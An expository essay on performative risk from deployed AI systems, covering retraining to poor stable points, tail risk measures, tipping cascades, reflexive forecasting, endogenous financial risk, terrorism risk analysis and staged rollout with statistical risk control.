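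A stable system is useful to someone assessing risk because data from its use describe its actual performance. But those data do not show whether another system would do better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable system can even be the worst one available. In a simple case of the paper's example, deploying a system with setting θ produces cases with the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where a negative loss is a gain. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Retraining therefore moves θ toward the stable setting, 0, where the loss is 0, even though every other setting produces a gain of θ²/4 when deployed.

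| Round | Deployed θ | Resulting z | Actual loss | Loss that retraining promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | −16 | −18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | −9 | −10.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | −5.1 | −5.7 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1 the operator has a gain of 16 and expects retraining to raise it to 18. After the retrained system goes into use, the gain is 9. Every later round also looks like an improvement when judged on the latest data, but makes things worse. The process ends at θ = 0, where the loss is higher than at any other setting and the operator sees no reason in the data to change anything.

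The sensitivity in this example, an upper limit on how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the settings, is 0.75. If it were below 0.5, θ = 0 would be the best setting. Above 1, each retraining would push θ further from zero, and it would never settle. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining reliably leads to the worst result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable and optimal systems lie close together when sensitivity is low.

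### Why tail measures move most

The table shows how the three standard measures change as p rises in the payment example. Value at risk (VaR) and ES are at the 99% level.

| p | Expected loss | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001M | 0 | 0.1M |
| 0.004 | 0.004M | 0 | 0.4M |
| 0.010 | 0.010M | 0 | M |
| 0.011 | 0.011M | M | M |

Suppose a bank loses an amount M to fraud with probability p, and otherwise loses nothing. If deploying an AI system raises p from 0.001 to 0.004, expected loss rises by 0.003M and 99% expected shortfall (ES) rises by 0.3M. The 99% value at risk (VaR) stays at 0 until p passes 0.01, then jumps to M. A bank that monitored only VaR would therefore not detect a tenfold rise in the probability of fraud, from 0.001 to 0.01.

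A general limit on how much ES can change depends on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) describes this distance as the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Total movement here is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. In the example, a probability of 0.003 has to move from a loss of 0 to a loss of M, so the distance is 0.003M.

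For losses, this distance equals the gap between the old and new VaR, averaged over every level u from 0 to 1:

W = ∫ |VaR_new(u) − VaR_old(u)| du.

ES adds up VaR only over the levels above β and divides by 1−β. The gap above β can't be larger than the gap over all levels, and therefore

|ES_new − ES_old| ≤ W/(1−β).

If an AI system shifts the distribution of losses by a Wasserstein distance W, expected loss can change by at most W, but expected shortfall (ES) can change by up to 100W at the 99% level and 1,000W at the 99.9% level. *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Kurbucz, 2026) proves a version of this bound for a wider family of risk measures. Value at risk (VaR) has no such limit. Suppose a loss of M occurs with probability p, and the loss is otherwise zero. If p rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the distribution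 shifts by only 0.0001M, but VaR at the 99% level rises from 0 to M.

The payment example exactly reaches the limit for ES at 99% because all the probability that moves ends up in the worst 1% of cases. If deployment instead added a processing cost of 0.003M to every use, the Wasserstein distance would be the same, but ES would rise by only 0.003M. Attackers are a particular problem for tail measures because they look for the failures that cause the largest losses.

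Expected loss and ES both quadruple in the example, so ES grows more only in absolute terms. Most real systems also have routine costs, which make ES grow more in relative terms too. If every use costs 0.01M regardless of fraud, the shift raises expected loss from 0.011M to 0.014M, or 27%, while ES rises from 0.11M to 0.41M, so the average could look almost normal even though the tail risk has nearly quadrupled.

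These errors can also lead the bank to choose the wrong system. Suppose the bank models how fraudsters will respond to each option, and each predicted loss distribution is within a distance of 0.001M of the true one. Each estimate of ES at 99% could then be wrong by up to 0.1M. If the bank underestimates one option's ES by 0.1M and overestimates the other's by 0.1M, it could choose the first even if its true ES is up to 0.2M higher. Kurbucz derives a general limit on this difference, which for ES alone is twice the model's error divided by 1−β.

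If the bank knew the sensitivity, ε, it could limit the damage in advance. A change in settings from θ to θ′ moves the distribution by at most ε times the size of the change, so if D(θ) is a distribution of losses, ES moves by at most ε|θ − θ′|/(1−β). The bank could use this bound to expand the system in limited steps, but it would first have to estimate ε. Miller and colleagues suggest deploying several settings, fitting a model of the distribution map to the results, and then choosing the settings that perform best under the model. They show that this works efficiently when each unit of change in the settings shifts outcomes by a constant amount. But if the map contains a jump, trials on one side of it provide little information about the other side.

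### Tipping points

The classic example of such a jump comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

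If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, and a survey of their average attitude to rioting would hardly distinguish them.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The share rioting stops changing when F(r) = r.

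Fraudsters could behave similarly if each waits to see enough others succeed before attacking a bank's system. Suppose p is 0.001 without them and each active fraudster adds 0.0001. With one active fraudster, p is 0.0011, VaR at 99% is 0 and ES is 0.11M. With all 100 active, p is 0.011, and both measures equal M. Which case occurs can depend on whether one fraudster needs to see one success or two. A small software update that made fraud slightly easier might be enough to move the bank from the first case to the second.

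With only 100 people, the jump is large but the sensitivity is still finite. In a smooth version of the model, the sensitivity has no upper limit. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. In that case, the equation's solution for the number of rioters jumps from about 6 to almost 100 as the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. An arbitrarily small change across that value has a very large effect, so any limit on sensitivity estimated from trials at lower standard deviations would be wrong.

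Tipping also undermines the assumption that the distribution map does not depend on history. In Granovetter's simplest model, people never stop rioting once they have joined, so restoring the old thresholds would not end the riot. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the welfare society loses when a deployment tips it from one stable pattern of behaviour into a worse one. They point out that this can happen even if the system works exactly as its designers intended.

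Real groups may be less fragile than Granovetter's model, in which people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who sometimes join early or hold back when they would normally join. At one of the noise levels, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. In the broken chain above, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would then have a 45% chance of joining on seeing a single rioter. The gap in the chain rarely stops the riot from spreading, and most of the unpredictability that Granovetter found disappears.

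This is good evidence that the dependence on one individual comes largely from assuming perfectly rigid thresholds. It is less reassuring about tipping in general, because in the same simulations, groups with no one willing to go first could still start by chance, and chance had a much stronger effect in larger groups. A bank whose system has had little fraud for a year may not have had its first chance outbreak yet.

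### Does crossing a threshold mean a large loss?

If tipping points cause the worst losses, it would be useful to convert the chance of crossing one into the chance of a loss of a given size. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theorem that does this. A control parameter c, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. Below a critical value c* the system stays in a safe state and the loss, Y, is zero. Above c* the system moves to a different state, which determines the loss. The theorem states that for large y,

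P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the probability of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the probability of crossing the threshold.

Part of this is correct and useful. Losses occur only after the threshold is crossed, so P(Y > y) cannot exceed P(crossing). A developer who keeps the chance of crossing below 1% also keeps the chance of a loss of any size below 1%, whatever happens beyond the threshold. To rely on this bound, the developer has to know where the threshold is and be right that nothing serious happens below it.

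The claimed equivalence does not follow. If the offset shrank to zero as y grew, the probability of a loss above y would approach the probability of crossing the threshold, so crossing would almost certainly cause an infinite loss. Perrier's main example also contradicts the theorem. In that example, the new state is proportional to the square root of the overshoot u = c − c*. If the loss is proportional to the state, a loss above y requires an overshoot proportional to y², so the offset grows with y. The new state is also close to zero just past the threshold, so there is no sudden jump.

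The implications of crossing depend on how loss varies with the overshoot. In the table, the chance of crossing is 1%, the overshoot after a crossing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and J is a fixed amount of money.

| Loss after crossing | Overshoot needed for a loss above y | P(Y > y) |
|---|---|---|
| J, whatever the overshoot | any | 1% for y below J, otherwise 0 |
| J√u | more than (y/J)² | 1% × (1 − y²/J²) for y below J, otherwise 0 |
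| J/u | less than J/y | 1% × J/y for y above J |

The equivalence holds in the first row, for losses up to J. The fraud cascade roughly fits this row, since fraud moves from one level to another and stays there. In the second row, large losses become steadily less likely and stop at J, so there is no heavy tail.

Only the third row produces the kind of tail that Perrier wants, known as a Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding y falls as a power of y. Perrier's proof does mention a state that diverges at the threshold, and the result for that case is easy to derive. Let the loss be J/uᵏ for some positive k. It exceeds y when u lies between 0 and (J/y)^(1/k). For large y this is a narrow band, across which the probability density of u is almost constant, at some value f. Therefore

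P(Y > y) ≈ f × (J/y)^(1/k).

With k = 1, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. With k of 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that expected loss and ES are infinite, although in practice every loss has some ceiling. Even then, a very large loss is far less likely than crossing. In the third row of the table, a loss above 100J has a probability of 0.01%, compared with 1% for crossing.

The diverging case also oddly implies that losses are largest just past the threshold and shrink further beyond it. Perrier gives no example of an AI system that behaves like this. If fraudsters or other users determine the control parameter, deployment can also change the probability of crossing the threshold, so the bank can't estimate that probability from records that predate the launch.

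### Can anyone predict the responses?

These problems would be much smaller if the bank could work out beforehand how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues argue that no amount of modelling will achieve this. One reason is that deploying a capable system on a large scale creates situations that have never existed, so no historical data describe them. Another is reflexivity, meaning that people who expect a system to predict their behaviour may behave differently in response. Their last reason is that people, institutions and algorithms have different beliefs and aims, and the number of ways they can interact soon becomes too large to model.

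They also reply to the objection that a sufficiently powerful AI system could do the modelling. To predict an opponent who observes and adapts, the system must model the opponent's model of the system, and so on without end. If it stops at some depth, it again treats part of the opponent's behaviour as fixed. They cite financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, and epidemics, where people change their behaviour when they hear the forecasts.

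The worry about reflexivity dates back to at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this need not happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the 1954 argument.

Let ŷ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome, also between 0 and 1, after people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for at least one forecast, which is then correct even after people react to it.

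Suppose an industry body publishes a forecast ŷ of p, and banks check payments more carefully when the forecast is higher, so that the outcome is R(ŷ) = 0.006 − 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 0.002 leads to an outcome of 0.005, and a forecast of 0.006 leads to 0.003. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 0.004 is correct because it leads to an outcome of 0.004. The forecaster can find this value by solving R(ŷ) = ŷ, without working through each successive reaction.

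The argument requires p to change continuously with the forecast. If banks tighten their checks only when the forecast is 0.003 or more, p might be 0.002 in that case and 0.005 otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by choosing forecasts at random. The industry body could announce 0.003 two thirds of the time and a figure just below it the rest of the time. The average outcome would be 0.003, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that, however abruptly people react, a forecaster can use a practical amount of computation to find forecasts that are right on average in this way.

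Forecasts can be accurate even when results are bad. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every such test of accuracy and have the highest possible performative risk. In the extreme case where people always make a forecast come true, a forecast of 50% is correct but leaves each outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would also be correct, and would leave no uncertainty. When several forecasts would each come true, accuracy alone does not determine which outcome society gets.

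Reflexivity is therefore the weakest of the three objections. Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private and public predictions suggests that a bank can also avoid part of the problem by keeping its risk estimate private. Fraudsters would still react to the system, but not to the estimate. Complexity is a more serious obstacle, though a bank that only needs to know p doesn't have to predict what each fraudster will do. Trivedi and colleagues expect the general kind of response to be predictable, even though the details are uncertain.

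Novelty is much harder to overcome. The 1954 results show that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing R, and before the first launch nobody has seen how people react. Perdomo's method learns how people react from forecasts already in use, so it can't supply an estimate before the launch. It can also need a lot of data when the harm is rare. For the simplest test, that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, the method is guaranteed to bring the error in p below 0.001, with 95% confidence, only after about 63 million rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and the method may learn faster in practice. But for the payment system, an error of 0.001 in p still means an error of 0.1M in ES at 99%.

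## How did finance and terrorism analysts meet this problem?

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models of past behaviour to set economic policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy, because the past behaviour depended on the old one. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. For example, unemployment might have been lower in years of high inflation. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the gain in jobs disappears. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and are able to do, which a new policy leaves unchanged, and working out their behaviour from that.

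In the mid-1970s, Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made the related point, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Limits on value at risk (VaR) are an example. VaR at 99% ignores losses with a probability below 1%, so a trader with a VaR limit can take a bet that has a 0.9% chance of losing a fortune and still report no risk.

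### Risk that traders create

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, applied this thinking to financial markets. They use "endogenous risk" for the risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates or amplifies, and "exogenous risk" for shocks that arrive from outside. Endogenous risk appears when people's reactions to their surroundings also change those surroundings. They compare exogenous risk to roulette and endogenous risk to poker. A roulette player can learn the odds from past spins because nobody's bet affects the wheel, but a poker player's results depend on what the others do.

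Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed violently under the crowds on its opening day in June 2000. A thousand people walking at random have almost no chance of all falling into step. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly with each extra person up to 156 people, and sharply after that.

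In markets, VaR limits can have the same effect as the swaying. When prices fall, a bank's measured VaR rises, because the bank estimates it from recent prices. The bank must then sell assets to get back under its limit, and the sales push prices down further.

Danielsson (2025), in *Endogenous Risk*, gives a numerical example. A bank owns 100 units of an asset priced at $10 each. It borrowed $800 of the $1,000, so its equity, the owners' share, is $200. It may hold assets worth at most five times its equity. Danielsson treats this as a limit on borrowing, but a VaR rule can give the same limit. If measured VaR is 20% of the value of the assets and equity must cover it, the assets can't exceed five times equity.

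Suppose bad news cuts the price to $9. The assets are now worth $900 and equity is $100, so the bank may hold only $500 of assets and sells $400 worth, or 44.4 units. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, this sale cuts it to $8.60. That reduces equity again and forces another, smaller sale. The price eventually settles at $8.49.

Danielsson's example keeps the limit fixed. In the last row of the table, measured VaR also rises from 20% to 25% of the assets' value after the first fall, and this rise lowers the limit to four times equity.

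| Case | Final price | Units the bank still holds | Bank's equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales do not move the price | $9.00 | 55.6 | $100 |
| Sales move the price, measured VaR stays at 20% | $8.49 | 42.9 | $73 |
| Sales move the price, measured VaR rises to 25% | $8.43 | 35.6 | $75 |

A bank that calculated its loss from a 10% price fall, with everything else unchanged, would have expected to lose $100. With a fixed limit, it loses $127. The higher VaR estimate leaves the bank slightly better off, because it sells more units at $9, but other owners of the asset end up with a lower price. A rule that protects each bank separately can therefore harm banks as a group.

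The number of sellers matters even more. If five such banks sell at once, the first round of sales cuts the price to $7. Each bank then owes $400 but has assets worth only $389, so all five are insolvent after a fall that one bank alone would have survived. In *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe the same loop in the financial crisis of 2007–9.

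### The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) looked for pairs of similar assets with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one, expecting the gap to close. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades profitable enough. According to Danielsson, in September 1997 it had $6.7 billion of capital and $126.4 billion of assets.

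The fund's VaR figures in 1998 implied that losing all its capital in one year would take a ten-standard-deviation move. A normal distribution gives that a probability of less than one in 10²³, but the fund was effectively bankrupt within months.

Danielsson and Shin describe how other traders contributed to LTCM's losses. LTCM's success attracted imitators, whose trades narrowed the price gaps and led everyone to borrow more. In July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed a trading desk that held similar positions. As traders unwound such positions, prices moved against everyone who still held them. Lenders demanded more collateral, which forced more sales. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, and in the first three weeks of September LTCM's equity fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then organised a rescue of about $3.6 billion.

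Danielsson and Shin call a collapse like LTCM's a near certainty under the right conditions, but this is easier to claim after the collapse has happened. The failure of the VaR figure doesn't prove their case either, because a normal distribution understates large price moves even when nobody is forced to sell. LTCM's bet that market volatility would return to its usual level provides better evidence. Danielsson notes that the bet later paid off for the firms that had rescued the fund, which suggests that forced selling had pushed prices away from their long-run values.

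### Stress tests and buffers

Banks and regulators had two main remedies, stress tests and capital buffers. A stress test calculates the losses in a chosen bad scenario, so no one has to estimate how likely that scenario is. A buffer is extra capital that a bank holds against losses.

Like VaR, a simple stress test leaves out the reactions of other traders. In Danielsson's example, testing the bank against a 10% price fall gives a loss of $100 and misses the other $27. Danielsson and Shin therefore argued that a stress test must include those reactions. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England tried this by asking roughly 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to the same shock, and then to the combined effects of their responses. Such an exercise can reveal that several firms plan to sell to the same buyers. But firms may act differently in a real crisis than they said they would.

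Buffers can stop the loop before it starts, but only if the bank is allowed to use them when losses arrive. If the bank in the example had begun with $280 of equity instead of $200, the fall to $9 would have left it with $180, just enough to support $900 of assets, and it would not have had to sell. But if measured VaR then rose to 25%, the bank would need $225 of equity and would have to sell assets.

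British regulators faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. Because prices were already falling, the test could have forced insurers to sell shares, so the regulators suspended it for several weeks. They relaxed it again in 2002. This probably prevented some forced sales, but it also loosened the safety standard just when a further fall seemed most likely.

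There is little firm evidence on how well these remedies work. In columns on the website Models and Risk, Danielsson argues that risk models are least reliable during market turmoil, and that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023 exposed the weakness of regulation based on buffers and risk measurement. Two failures are not enough to show that buffers don't work, because nobody knows how many other banks would have failed without them. Bank regulators have replaced VaR with expected shortfall (ES) in some of their rules. This closes the trader's loophole, but ES alone does not account for forced sales.

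### When ordinary measures are good enough

Danielsson and Shin accept that the standard measures, which treat risk as exogenous, do little harm when markets are calm, when a trader is small compared with the market, or when traders hold varied positions. Someone who owns one unit of the asset in the example moves the price by only 0.1% by selling it. For that person, past prices are a reasonable guide, and modelling everyone else's behaviour would add a lot of work for little benefit.

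The difficulty is that small traders can together affect a market as much as a large one. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as their price falls. Formal portfolio insurance programmes covered only about 3% of the market's value. But when prices fell by about 10% in three days, the programmes required $12 billion of sales, and the funds had sold only $4 billion by the weekend. On the Monday, with the rest still to sell, US share prices fell by more than a fifth.

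Calm markets can also be misleading. When prices are steady, measured VaR falls and banks may hold more assets for the same equity, which makes the next round of forced sales larger. Danielsson and Shin add that risk management exists for crises, so good performance in quiet markets is weak evidence of its value.

### Attackers who choose their targets

After the 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which ports, power stations and other targets to protect. Its analysts borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineering, where fault and event trees trace how one failure leads to another. They scored targets with the formula

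Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage. The product of the three is an expected loss.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. These correlations are likely because terrorists prefer vulnerable targets where an attack would have serious consequences. Cox also argued that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of assigning a probability to each attack.

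Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use invented data to show how the formula can lead a defender to protect the wrong target. The defender can protect only one of two targets, A or B. Some attackers are highly trained and others are not, but the defender doesn't know this and sees only the totals in the last row.

| Attackers | Successful attacks on A | Successful attacks on B |
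|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The two targets suffered about the same number of attacks, but attacks on A succeeded four times as often as attacks on B. If the damage is the same, the formula ranks A first. Suppose the defender protects A so well that every attacker switches to B. Based on the totals, the defender expects 11% of attacks to succeed. But both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often at B as at A. If those success rates hold, about 49% of all attacks will succeed, compared with 29% before the defender did anything. Protecting B instead, and so driving every attacker to A, would have cut the figure to 27%.

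However, 11 elite attacks on B are a small sample, and the elite attackers may have chosen unusually easy occasions. If so, they would succeed less often once they attacked B routinely. But by the same arithmetic, protecting A still increases successful attacks as long as the elite succeed at B more than about half the time.

Defenders of the formula replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real security decisions. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know, and that nobody had shown that the formula did better than chance. The first answer is convincing. On the second point, a toy example is enough to show that the formula can fail, but neither side had the data to show how often it fails in practice.

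### Planning for what attackers might know

A defender can keep a risk ranking secret so that attackers can't avoid the targets at the top. Brown and Cox show that secrecy is not enough if attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success against target A and 60% against target B. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. The attacker cares only whether the attack succeeds.

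The standard analysis predicts an attack on B, so the defender puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack would work. The table shows expected deaths under each defence, depending on what the attacker can investigate. If both attacks would work, the attacker chooses A.

| Defence | Neither target | B only | Both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
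| All at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is best if the attacker can't investigate either target, and splitting the protection is best in the other two cases. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst case for splitting is 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for protecting only B. But if the attacker can't investigate either target, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting only B. Researchers have since extended this method of working with a set of possible probabilities to fleets of AI agents.

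Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both targets, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. This is true of the number of attacks but not of deaths. With no protection, expected deaths are 600,000 if the attacker has no extra information and 720,000 if the attacker can investigate both targets, because the research only rules out attacks that would have failed.

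Cox's preferred remedy was a two-level model, a simple form of game theory. For each possible defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response, then picks the defence that does best against that response. This follows Lucas's advice to start from what people want. The model is only as good as the analyst's picture of the attacker's aims and knowledge. Brown and Cox also favoured resilience, such as designing a power grid to keep working whichever part an attacker hits. Resilience requires fewer guesses about attackers than any ranking of targets.

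There is little evidence that game-theoretic models predict attacks. RMS, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, wrote ten years after the 2001 attacks that its game-theoretic model had proved highly consistent with later attacks and plots, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. A model can also be right about the kinds of targets terrorists prefer and still be badly wrong about how often they will attack.

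### What AI traders change

Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to strengthen existing feedback loops more than it creates new ones. Most financial institutions are likely to use the same few models, so more of them will sell the same assets at the same time, like the five banks that became insolvent together. AI can also speed up the search for positions that pass a regulator's stress test while the underlying risk stays the same, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

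Danielsson also thinks AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a crisis, whoever sells first gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, the banks that moved first lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Central banks can't currently lend within minutes or hours, and an AI system has more reason to sell at once if it predicts that help won't come in time. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model and also finds that AI makes crises faster and more severe, and that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how effective the authorities are. Danielsson's columns therefore call for emergency lending that starts automatically.

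AI traders could also calm a market by buying when a price fall is small and temporary. Simulations show both effects. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew it, even when the fund was sound. An agent that lost money early by staying in tended not to stay again, so it never learned that staying was usually profitable. Agents based on large language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling.

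*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which prices moved closer to fair value as language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The language-model traders behaved similarly, but this did not destabilise the market because they could tell how far the price was from fair value and traded to close the gap. In the LTCM crisis, traders had to sell even if they believed prices were too low, so good judgment about value would not have been enough to keep the market stable.

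No financial crisis has yet tested autonomous AI traders on a large scale. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2026 that investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). She expected use of autonomous agents to grow quickly and said officials were considering switches that could halt trading across the whole market.

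### Records of past losses

Finance has long price records that include several crises. Many of the rules that force traders to sell are also written down, so an analyst can estimate who would have to sell at $9 and how much. Terrorism analysts have less data. RMS notes that the record of terrorism is much shorter than that of hurricanes or earthquakes, and that people often give this as a reason for insurers' caution. Still, there have been enough attacks and foiled plots to show which targets terrorists tend to choose.

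A bank with an AI payment system is closer to the position of finance analysts than of terrorism analysts, because attempted fraud is common and the bank can see within months how fraudsters respond. If no AI system has ever caused a particular kind of catastrophe, there are no past losses to study, and nobody has seen how people, institutions and other AI systems would react as it unfolded. Analysts can still build a game-theoretic model of such an event, but they have no past cases to check its assumptions against.

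## Can a system be rolled out in steps that keep risk below a limit?

If a bank can observe how fraudsters respond to its AI system, it can let the system approve a few payments, measure the losses, and give it more authority only if the losses are far enough below the bank's limit. The bank then doesn't have to predict the whole response before the launch. Deciding how large each step can be is hard, because data from the current stage reflect only the response to that stage, and the next step may provoke a stronger one.

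### Loosening a threshold

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns gradual rollout into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. Its example is a lender whose model predicts each applicant's probability of default. The lender sets a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and the system automatically approves anyone whose predicted probability is at most 1 − θ and sends everyone else to a human. The loss is 1 if the system approves someone who then defaults, and 0 otherwise. At θ = 1 humans handle essentially every application, so the system causes no losses. Lowering θ saves human work but approves more people who default, and applicants may learn what lowers their predicted probability and adjust their applications.

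The lender starts at the safe end and collects a batch of applications. It may then lower the threshold from θ to θ′ only if

measured loss + sampling margin + τ(θ − θ′) ≤ α.

The measured loss is the loss θ′ would have produced on the batch just collected. The sampling margin allows for the chance that the batch was unusually good. The last term guards against deployment-induced shift. Its rate, τ, is the most the lender thinks applicants' responses can add to the average loss per unit of change in the threshold. The lender moves to the lowest threshold that passes, collects a new batch there and repeats the calculation.

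For illustration, suppose α is 0.30, τ is 2 and the current threshold is 0.60.

| New threshold | Measured loss | Sampling margin | Guard | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.03 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.290 | allowed |
| 0.54 | 0.165 | 0.03 | 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 | 0.315 | refused |

If the measured loss changes evenly between these two thresholds, the lowest threshold that passes is 0.546. The guard then starts again from zero, because the next batch already contains the applicants' response to 0.546. Suppose the measured loss in that batch is 0.20, so the response added about 0.04. After subtracting the sampling margin, the lender has 0.07 left for another step and can move to about 0.518. If the response had been as strong as the guard allowed for, the measured loss would have been 0.27 and the rollout would have stopped.

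The reasoning follows Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split of performative risk. The measured loss and its margin cover the new threshold's loss on today's applicants, and the guard covers the change that deployment causes.

### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the lender deploys has a performative risk of at most α. With the same probability, the final threshold's risk is no more than a chosen amount, Δα, below α, so the lender isn't far more cautious than necessary. To cover all the steps, the procedure divides δ by the largest number of steps it might take. A higher guard rate means more steps and therefore a wider sampling margin at each one.

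The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The lender knows a threshold at which the loss is zero.
- For any given application, raising the threshold never increases the loss, and the loss changes continuously with the threshold.
- Losses lie within a fixed range, and each batch is an independent sample from the distribution that the current threshold produces.
- That distribution depends only on the current threshold, so past thresholds leave no trace.
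- The distribution of losses has a finite sensitivity, and τ is at least as large.
- Batches are large enough for the chosen δ and Δα. If they are too small, the procedure simply returns the safe threshold.

The calculation also needs an outcome for every application in the batch, including those that went to a human. If the human rejects an applicant, the lender never finds out whether that person would have defaulted. A bank that holds suspicious payments has the same problem unless it investigates enough of them to know how many were fraudulent.

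### The credit-scoring simulations

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, about 10,000 of whom had fallen seriously behind on payments. They first used a subset in which defaulters made up 43% of applicants. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted default probability by 0.3 without changing their true chance of default, and did so whenever this was enough for automatic approval.

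The limit α was 0.30, δ was 10%, Δα was 0.082, and each batch contained 2,000 applications. Because the researchers had written the response rule, they could calculate that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The risk stayed under the limit with guard rates τ above 1.38, as the theorem predicts, and also with some lower rates. With τ at 1 or 2, almost no runs ended outside the target range, and the failure rate reached 10% only when τ was lowered to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The calculated bound was therefore about three to seven times higher than the guard rate the simulation needed.

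This excess caution slows the rollout by raising the guard rate, but it also means a lender that slightly underestimates the sensitivity may still be safe. However, the simulated applicants all responded at once and by a fixed rule, which real applicants would not do.

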